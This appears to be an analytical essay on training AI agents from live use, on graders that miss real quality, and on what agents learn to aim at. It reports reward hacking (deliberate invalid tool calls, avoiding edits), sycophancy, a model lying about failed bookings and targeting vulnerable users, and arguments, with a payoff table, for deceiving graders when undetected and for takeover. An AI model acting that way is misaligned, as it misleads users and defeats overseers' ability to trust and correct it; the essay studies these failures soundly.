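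Cursor hasn't replaced built environments with training on live use. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company attributes a later improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that companies in other industries mostly confine live RL to one narrow part of a larger system, and deploy it more often where repeated decisions produce dense logs and frequent feedback. Tab fits that description closely, but an agent that works alone for a day does not.

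### Reward hacking with real customers

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores. One arose because Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Suppose a task gives the agent a 30% chance of earning +1 and a 70% chance of earning −1, for an average of −0.4. The agent does better by deliberately making an invalid call, which removes the example from training. Composer learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor stopped it by counting those calls as failures.

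Feng saw nearly the same thing in a simulated environment. His company dropped any episode that timed out, and on hard problems the agent learned to make many slow tool calls in quick succession until it timed out. A rule for cleaning the data becomes part of the reward, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way.

Composer also learned a subtler way to exploit its reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Good programmers sometimes do this too, but nothing in the reward ever pushed Composer back toward editing. The share of responses containing an edit would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

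Jackson and colleagues think that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get things done and will object. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then raising it produces a better model by definition. That's true, but the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and users can object only to what they notice. Cursor found that its agent was asking too many questions because it monitored the agent's behaviour, and it would have needed a different monitor to find a problem that left the rate of edits unchanged.

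### What the logs leave out

Some users leave without saying why. Suppose 100 people get a bad result, and 60 complain while 40 just switch to another product. An update that makes the agent politer about its failures might cut the complaints to 40 but raise the number who leave to 60. Complaints would fall by a third even though more people left, and the next round of training data would contain nothing from those who had gone.

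Like other records of real work, the logs can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different reply. Feng's company is working on ways around this, such as training on written comments instead of numerical scores. One of its methods, self-distillation, has so far taught models specific new behaviours, and Feng calls its wider use an open question. *Learning on the Job* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and argues that agents can learn enough from the feedback they receive in their ordinary work. This approach needs no policy gradient, but it still lacks the customer's reaction to a different reply.

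Some actions, such as deleting a customer's database, are too harmful to let an agent try on real users and learn from their feedback. Developers have to teach agents to avoid these actions using simulations or records of accidents.

Customers can also keep their data out of training. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, a copy of Cursor's terms on a site that tracks such documents, shows that Cursor may train on prompts, code and editor actions if a user turns off Privacy Mode. Under the June 2026 wording, which ConductAtlas also keeps and Cursor revised in July, Cursor would not train on a customer's data with the setting on. A bank has more reason than a hobbyist to keep Privacy Mode on, so the training data probably underrepresent companies where mistakes do the most harm.

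Customers also have to trust that the company follows its terms. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry from around the time of the sale. An inquiry doesn't show that any confidential data reached SpaceX, but such doubts could lead more customers to withhold their data.

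### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering people, the responses validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

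OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI usually finds these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down tends to mean that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

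An invented example shows how a change of weighting can do this:

| Answer | Main score | Approval score | Total at 80% main, 20% approval | Total at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.74** | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.75** |

Neither score changes between the last two columns, but training would reinforce the frank answer under one weighting and the flattering answer under the other.

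OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it released this one because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test, a form of deployment evaluation, was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

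OpenAI did find the problem in real use once it looked at that use differently. After two days of monitoring the full release, the company was convinced that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

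The case doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Training on approval alone

An experiment from five months earlier gives cleaner evidence about approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, other language models gave the feedback, and the update made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts, lasted only one or two turns, and covered personal problems, travel bookings, decisions about risky actions, and politics.

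In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the model told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in the conversations about personal problems harder to exploit, so that only 2% still approved when the model encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise this 2% from hints about their character, and it encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

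Even a small group of vulnerable users could affect the training. Suppose they make up 2% of all users, and harmful encouragement raises their approval from 20% to 90%. Average approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points, but no other user's feedback offsets the gain, because the model treats everyone else as before. An A/B test would show a small improvement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

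The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each update. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then steered people away from booking, which was harder for the second model to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted the 2% scored no worse than the original.

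How far this applies to real products is uncertain. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users' gullibility into the prompts, and real people may give fewer clues that they are gullible. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now small and old. They ruled out testing on real users because of cost and ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which models trained on ratings from real people learned to mislead them about whether answers were correct.

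### Rating the advice after seeing what happened

One response is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the specifications of the three available. If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the assistant can earn a high score by falsely claiming that one of them has 8K.

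In Liang and colleagues' method, a language model simulates what happens next. The simulated customer buys a television, finds out whether it has 8K, and only then rates the assistant. The simulator isn't given the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't improve its score by making the product sound better. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because the assistant still gains nothing by misleading anyone.

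The researchers trained models on 10,000 comparisons from simulated customers, then tested them on 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase. Everyone rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements, though people who bought nothing had no new information for the second rating. The utility score is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

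| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at end-of-conversation ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants and slightly preferred the one that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

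This is good evidence that a short delay can remove an incentive to mislead. But the delayed result was unusually easy to simulate because it followed directly from the product's specifications. The outcome of a year-long software project can't be looked up that way, so the simulator would have to guess. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more adaptable simulation.

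Progress on long-term outcomes in live systems has been slow. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in RL, concludes that conversational systems built on language models can personalise their answers well but don't yet use their reasoning to improve long-term outcomes.

### Waiting for real results

A company could also wait for the actual result before scoring. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

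When a company trains a model on live use, feedback that takes a few hours fits into the training cycle, but feedback that takes a month doesn't. Suppose Cursor scored each edit by whether it had caused trouble after 30 days. With a release every five hours, the model would have changed 144 times before the score arrived, and the correction for old data gets noisier the more the model has changed. Releasing a new version only once a month would limit Cursor to 12 updates a year. Training on live use therefore favours fast signals, even when the company's own logs contain slower ones. The slower signals are more useful for checking whether a faster substitute predicts them.

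When users can check the whole result before they react, their feedback covers both the situation and the outcome. Someone who asks for a chart can see whether it's the right one. Live training on the accounting firm's task would include the vague request, the real repository and the two colleagues editing the same files, all of which the practice tasks lacked. But the manager sees only the faster page and is pleased with it, and nobody has a reason to remove the copied tax logic. The change would score well on both of Composer's measures of quality, lasting edits and fewer complaints, months before the copied logic produces the first wrong invoice.

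## What does judging agents by their work in real use show that training scores miss?

Judging the same work with both an automatic grader and the people who would have to work with the result can show what a score misses. Researchers have done this for code and scientific research, and there are looser comparisons for shops and whole companies. When the two judgments differ, the agent may have done poor work, or the grader may have measured the wrong thing. Sometimes the work is good enough, but the organisation around the agent can't make use of it.

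### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a *pull request*. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, read the proposal and either merge it into the main version or ask for revisions.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real issues from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The projects' programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent's code passed all of the programmers' tests, which the agent never saw, in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). The researchers then read 15 of its pull requests, one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood.

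| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the code that passed had about as many problems as the code that failed, though four pull requests are a very small sample. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a pull request that passed, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. So the agent had done useful work, but full marks would count the job as finished when the code still needed repairs.

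A larger study followed in March. METR (2026) paid four active maintainers to review 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The issues came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used to measure SWE-Master. The maintainers weren't told which pull requests came from a model. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had merged years before. METR therefore divided every model's result by 0.68, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%.

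Even after this correction, the maintainers' verdicts were 24 points below the test scores on average, and they would have turned down roughly half of the solutions that passed. Many of the rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the code broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. METR also estimated how long a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The answer was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. (Both numbers are rough, since few of the benchmark's tasks are long.)

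METR leaves open the possibility that the agents could produce mergeable work. Each had one try and no reviewer comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Training only on tests also does little to teach an agent to write documentation or follow a project's conventions unasked.

It is unclear whether newer models have closed the gap. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates in METR's data, but the uncertainty is large, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only the best model of each period counts. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line fitted METR's merge rates better than a rising one, and concluded that language models hadn't become better programmers for over a year, but five models are weak evidence for that. The reasons for rejection also changed.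 Claude Opus 4 had about the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures involved only code quality.

The nearest thing to newer evidence is FrontierCode, a benchmark published by the company Cognition in June 2026 that scores agents on whether maintainers would merge their work. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest subset, 13.4%. Newer agents can evidently still fail this standard on hard tasks, but the benchmark's tasks differ from METR's, so the score can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

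### Tests that reject correct work

Graders also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

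In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. An agent can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose from where faulty tests were most likely. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark if the rest are sound. That selection also explains why METR found wrongly rejected solutions in only 1 of the 27 issues it checked.

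A test that's too strict can even make a model look better than it is. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The model passed because it had seen the answer, while an agent that worked out a different correct fix would have scored 0.

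OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks.

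These are benchmarks, but developers build many training environments the same way, from accepted fixes and the tests that came with them. Suppose 24 of 64 attempts at an issue are correct, but only 4 of those happen to use the function name that the tests expect. GRPO would reinforce those 4 and penalize the other 20 correct attempts as heavily as the 40 incorrect ones.

Cheating makes scores even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) used its own software tasks to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating.

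### Research questions without a test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents do on work that, unlike software, doesn't come with tests. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote.

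The agents did all the engineering. They fixed rented computers that crashed, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People stepped in only for things like fixing a bug in the scaffold, extending a deadline and asking for unreadable drafts to be rewritten. But the researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled what the authors had first tried. But the agents tested these ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried several ways to detect distribution shift, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

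Here too, both automatic reviewers and the authors judged the agents' work. One external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, though it usually returned a "weak reject" for work that the authors rejected outright. It also found many of the faults that the authors found, but it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

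Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic reviewer could be used to train better researchers. Their experiment can't show that this reviewer is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain the result. The researchers repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found real shifted data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. The failures therefore seem to come from the agents' judgement. However, the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The task also required a paper, which may have encouraged the agents to write up a negative result instead of starting again. Some of the lead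 researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Six days is also far less than the months the authors had. The study can't show what an agent would do with an author's comments after the first week, and such comments are how a junior researcher usually learns that an approach is a dead end.

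### A simulated shop and a real one

A shop seems easier to judge than a research paper because success can be judged by whether it makes a profit. Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, has had agents run both a simulated shop and a real one. In the simulation, the better models made money on average, but some runs failed when an agent misread a delivery date and never resumed trading.

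In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with people from Andon Labs doing the physical work. The shop lost money. Customers messaged Claude and talked it into discounts. After someone asked for a tungsten cube, it began stocking metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

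The original simulation did not include bargaining, joke requests or real payments. Its agents could practise pricing for months without meeting a customer who asked for a discount because a colleague had got one.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer Claude models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a second agent as its manager. It mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still talk it into bad decisions. It was ready to agree to a contract for future onion deliveries until someone pointed out that American law forbids them. Because the model and the tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to either alone. Many of the customers also worked at an AI company and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper. An ordinary shop might be easier to run, or its customers might cheat more seriously.

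### More code, but not much more software

A company that uses agents cares about what its customers get, which depends on many people as well as the agent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers, before and after the change. With all generations of tools up to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the versions that go out to users.

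Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak link: the steps that people still do hold back the ones that AI has sped up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows how strong the effect can be. With AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ given equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output

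$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If both start at 1 and $A$ rises to 2.8, output goes up by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would bring the gain to just 26%. Adding 10% more human effort to the first case, though, would lift it from 24% to 36%. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

Part of the drop from 180% to 30% may instead come from the measure. A commit can be any size, so an agent that saves its work more often will appear more productive without producing more. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately while total use didn't rise. The new apps may be poor, but people also have limited time for apps, which a better agent can't change.

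Newer tools seem to have helped the people who use them. In a trial by METR, early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR (2026) reported in February that more recent models speed developers up, probably by more than its raw data suggest, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. For the same reason, METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable.

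### Who still reads the code

One of the human steps is review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how review changed at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

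| Measure | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. Other things were changing at the company too, so the researchers more cautiously estimate that AI itself raised output by a factor of 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A firm with old accounting software might therefore gain much less.

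The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and the merge rate fell by six points, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. This looks much better than METR's result, where maintainers would have turned down half of the work that passed. The difference may be partly because developers at this company could correct an agent's work before proposing it, and because a company may not insist on the standards of a large open-source project. But pull requests were also getting less human review. Their number had risen 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, and the share with no human review had grown from about 11% in early 2025 to about 32% in the company's later figures.

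So the merge rate measured something different by the end, and other projects show a similar change. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, human review generally declines as signs of AI automation increase. The review rate for pull requests written with AI was a median of 8.1 points lower than for others, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code may account for it. If a developer used merges as a training score, the grading would have become more lenient as agents produced more.

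He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes soon needed repair. Within 7 or 14 days of such a change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. That's reasonable evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It's much weaker evidence against slower damage, because the share of AI-written code rose most steeply after November 2025 and the records stop in April 2026. The accounting firm's copied tax logic would have passed all these checks, and its eventual repair would have been counted as one more bug fix. Bug fixes per developer did rise 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but without records linking each fix to the code that caused the fault, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old mistakes or new ones.

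## What will an agent aim at over periods longer than any it was trained on?

The software company's records end a few months after the steepest rise in its AI-written code, and a training episode covers a much shorter period than those few months. Nobody scores what an agent does after the episode ends, so its later behaviour depends on what it learned to aim at during training.

An agent *aims* at a result if its choices tend to bring that result about in many situations, including new ones. It needn't be conscious to do this. Suppose the accounting firm puts an agent in charge of its export page for ten years. An agent that aims at what the manager wants will report the duplicated tax logic as soon as it finds it, but one that aims at good reviews from the manager may hide the problem when reporting it would hurt its reviews more. The manager might see no difference between the two agents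 in the first few weeks.

### Ngo and Christiano's three questions

The 2021 exchange between Ngo and Christiano is largely about this problem. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people slowly lose control of where society is heading. A police force, for example, might end up with a system that reduces reports of crime rather than crime itself. Ngo was sceptical because he thought a system would have to reason very broadly to suppress reports for years against human opposition, and he couldn't see how anyone would train such reasoning on a simple measure. He asked, for instance, how you would train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion gets you arrested a few months later.

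After several rounds, Ngo reduced the disagreement to three questions:

1. What data will developers realistically be able to train agents on?
2. What kinds of generalisation should we expect from that data?
3. How well will people be able to tell that the agents are doing the wrong thing?

Ngo and Christiano were closer on data than they had first seemed. Ngo accepted that records of long real-world projects might play a significant part in training. But he thought an agent would already need dependable aims by then, because otherwise it would never find rewards that arrive only after months of sensible work. He also doubted that developers would have enough of this data to change those aims much. Christiano wasn't sure why the aims had to come first. His one-day forecaster, for example, didn't seem to need any particular motive before it could learn to predict further ahead.

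Most of the disagreement concerned the other two questions.

### Ngo's case for following instructions

Ngo argued that a long task is usually a different task from its short version. You could reduce reported crime over the next ten minutes by not answering the phone, but over ten years you would have to deal with elections, newspapers and surveys of victims. Practice at the ten-minute version therefore teaches an agent very little about what "reduce reported crime" would mean over ten years, and training is unlikely to give it that specific aim for the longer period.

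A more general aim, such as following instructions, could carry over to longer periods. If developers give an agent thousands of different instructions, each provides some evidence about what following instructions involves. Ngo expected this to be enough to pin the aim down reasonably well. An agent that has learned this aim could take on a year-long project because somebody asked it to, and it would have no special preference for goals that are easy to measure.

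In ordinary RL, the instruction is part of the model's input, while the reward goes to the training algorithm and need not be shown to the model. For much of training the model might not have a concept of reward, just as humans evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. Ngo therefore thought it more natural for an agent's aims to form around what people intend than around reward, because the agent can observe what people intend and it predicts reward very well. He admitted that this argument gets weaker whenever an agent can earn more reward by fooling people than by obeying them, but he thought agents would be bad at fooling people for most of their training.

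His answer on detection relied on the difference between training feedback and deployment evaluation. Suppose an agent has learned to please its graders, and a team of economists spends three years studying its effects on the firms that use it. The agent has never trained on anything like the economists' methods, so its habit of pleasing graders shouldn't help it much. If it does well anyway, the simplest explanation is that it follows instructions. An agent that seeks good ratings could also do well, but only with a particular version of that aim that extends to judges and methods it has never encountered. The more the evaluation differs from the training, the fewer bad aims would lead an agent to do well in both.

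### Christiano's case for high ratings

Christiano agreed that long tasks differ from short ones, but he didn't think this favoured following instructions over doing what the person giving them would rate highly. Both goals apply to every task in training, and the second extends to a ten-year task as naturally as the first.

Christiano also thought it quite likely that this aim would do significantly better in training, because the score is a rating. An agent that follows instructions without regard to the grader is at a disadvantage whenever the grader is wrong. Suppose a task asks for a faster export page, and the grader times the page on three sample files. One agent speeds up the page. Another stores the finished results for those three files and leaves everything else as slow as before. Both pass, but if the second approach is easier to get right, a larger share of the attempts that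 use it will pass, and training will favour it.

Christiano himself noted that "high ratings" could mean the number that the training algorithm uses, the number stored in the dataset, or whatever the sensors recorded. These agree during training, so training doesn't determine which one the agent aims at. They differ when the agent gets an opportunity to change the dataset. Christiano also thought that an agent with some of these aims might eventually confirm that it was no longer subject to any training process. It would then be in a situation unlike anything in its training, and it would be unclear what it was aiming at.

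Christiano also argued that developers try several training methods and keep the one whose agents do best in evaluation. Ngo objected that developers design training to get what they really want, and care about an evaluation only as far as it measures that. Christiano replied that the evaluation is, by definition, their best attempt to measure what they really want, so any choice they make by looking at results must rely on it.

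The key question, as one commenter put it, is whether deployment evaluation is closer to training feedback or to what people really want. If it mostly resembles training, we learn little new when an agent passes. If it is close to people's real goals, passing without having trained on it is good evidence about the agent's aims.

### A week, a year and a century

Christiano gave an example in which an agent is trained on people's ratings of its work after one week and evaluated on their ratings after one year. What people really care about is how they would rate the work after 100 years. He thought this was much easier than the actual situation, because even the final goal is a human rating, but he still saw a significant probability that agents would work well for a year but not indefinitely. Developers could make agents more likely to keep working well by selecting those that also do well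 over two years and training them on a small amount of two-year data.

Three possible aims show why the year of good results may not help:

| Aim | Training, when the grader notices everything important | Training, when the agent could fool the grader | One-year evaluation by careful reviewers | Years that nobody evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people meant | Good work, high score | Honest work, sometimes a lower score | Good verdict | Good work |
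| High ratings | Good work, high score | Fools the grader, higher score | Good verdict, if it can predict what the reviewers will check | Pleases whoever still gives ratings, or alters the records |
| Some other goal, which good ratings serve for now | Good work, high score | Fools the grader, higher score | Good verdict, as long as staying in use serves the goal | Pursues the other goal |

When the grader notices everything, the three aims lead to the same work and the same score, so these episodes can't favour one over another. If the agent could fool the grader, the aims lead to different work, but the wrong ones score higher. A careful evaluation will expose an agent that has only learned tricks for its weekly grader, but not one that can predict what the reviewers will look for. Once an agent can do that, good results no longer show which aim it has, because its behaviour would differ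 only in the years that nobody checks.

Some invented probabilities show how much a year of evaluation is worth. Here the developer starts out thinking it as likely as not that the agent aims at what people meant:

| Aim | Before evaluation | Chance of passing one year | After passing one year | After passing many years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people meant | 50% | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| High ratings from the weekly grader only | 40% | 30% | 17% | about 0% |
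| Anything that does well under every check | 10% | 99% | 14% | 17% |

The figures after one year come from multiplying each starting probability by the chance of passing, then dividing by the total (0.495 + 0.12 + 0.099 = 0.714). Evaluation helps a lot here, raising the chance of the intended aim from 50% to 69% in the first year and to 83% with further years, because it removes the agents that had learned only to please the weekly grader. This illustrates Ngo's argument. The example also illustrates Christiano's, because the odds between the intended aim and the aim that survives every check stay at five to one however many years the developer waits.

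So the starting odds matter a great deal, and nobody knows them. Christiano thought that if people really tried, their chance of getting agents with some helpful aim was at least 25% to 50% and at most 50% to 75%. Ngo said he had no strong opinion on how likely agents were to learn to seek high ratings. By the end, Christiano wasn't sure they had a large quantitative disagreement.

Ngo also thought the example set too high a standard. He found "aligned indefinitely" hard to think about, and preferred to ask whether an agent trained over periods of a week would go wrong badly enough over a year to cause a disaster. If people mostly use the agent for separate tasks, a great deal would have to go wrong before it carried out a systematic plan to deceive them.

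### How much can slow selection teach?

Ngo also doubted that evaluation would produce skilled deceivers because trial and error over a year is too slow to achieve much. In his view, people get almost all their results from deliberate design and from trial and error over days or weeks. If agents' behavior does extend from a week to a year, he argued, either somebody designed a training method that works over longer periods, or the agents are deceiving people for reasons of their own. He did not think year-long selection could have steered them into deception.

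A rough calculation supports him. A developer who runs 16 different agents for a year and keeps the best one gets at most 4 bits of information from that choice. Ten years of this gives at most 40 bits, while a single training update with 1,024 pass-or-fail scores can carry up to 1,024. Selection at 4 bits a year is too little to build the skill of fooling expert reviewers.

But a developer might not need to build it. Christiano suggested that a model may already have learned everything it needs to know about the world, so that training only has to select its motive, which could take very little data. If 16 motives are equally likely and the model has the skills to act on any of them, it takes 4 bits to pick one out. Ngo's argument therefore holds if the agent has to learn to deceive evaluators through slow selection, but fails if it gets that skill from pretraining or short practice tasks.

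Developers train agents, for good reasons, to negotiate, write persuasively and find weaknesses in software, but all of these skills would also help an agent deceive an evaluator. I think this part of the argument favours Christiano.

### Cotra's training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra works through a case in which an agent learns to satisfy its evaluators and later turns on them. An imaginary company called Magma trains a model named Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people at a computer. After that it goes through RL on a huge range of tasks, including mathematics puzzles, games, programming and business advice. People decide the rewards, though they sometimes defer to an automatic score. Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks".

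She makes three assumptions: the company builds the most powerful model it can, the method is enough to produce a model that can transform science, and the company takes only basic safety precautions. She doesn't claim that all three are true, but she thinks that if they are, AI systems are more likely than not to take over.

The argument depends on Alex knowing its own situation. A model that can do machine-learning research would understand how developers train models, and it would learn a lot from ordinary feedback about the people who give the rewards. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. It could notice when a false or flattering answer would get more reward than an honest one. Training would then push it towards what she calls "playing the training game", or doing whatever gets the most reward, including looking safe.

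More careful grading catches more deception, but an agent can still gain by deceiving when it won't be caught. Suppose an agent gets 100 chances to deceive a grader, and people would discover the deception in 90 of them. Each successful deception earns one extra point, and each discovered one loses a point. An agent that deceives every time loses 80 points overall, while one that deceives only in the 10 cases people would miss gains 10.

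| Strategy | Points gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Always deceive | 10 − 90 = −80 |
| Never deceive | 0 |
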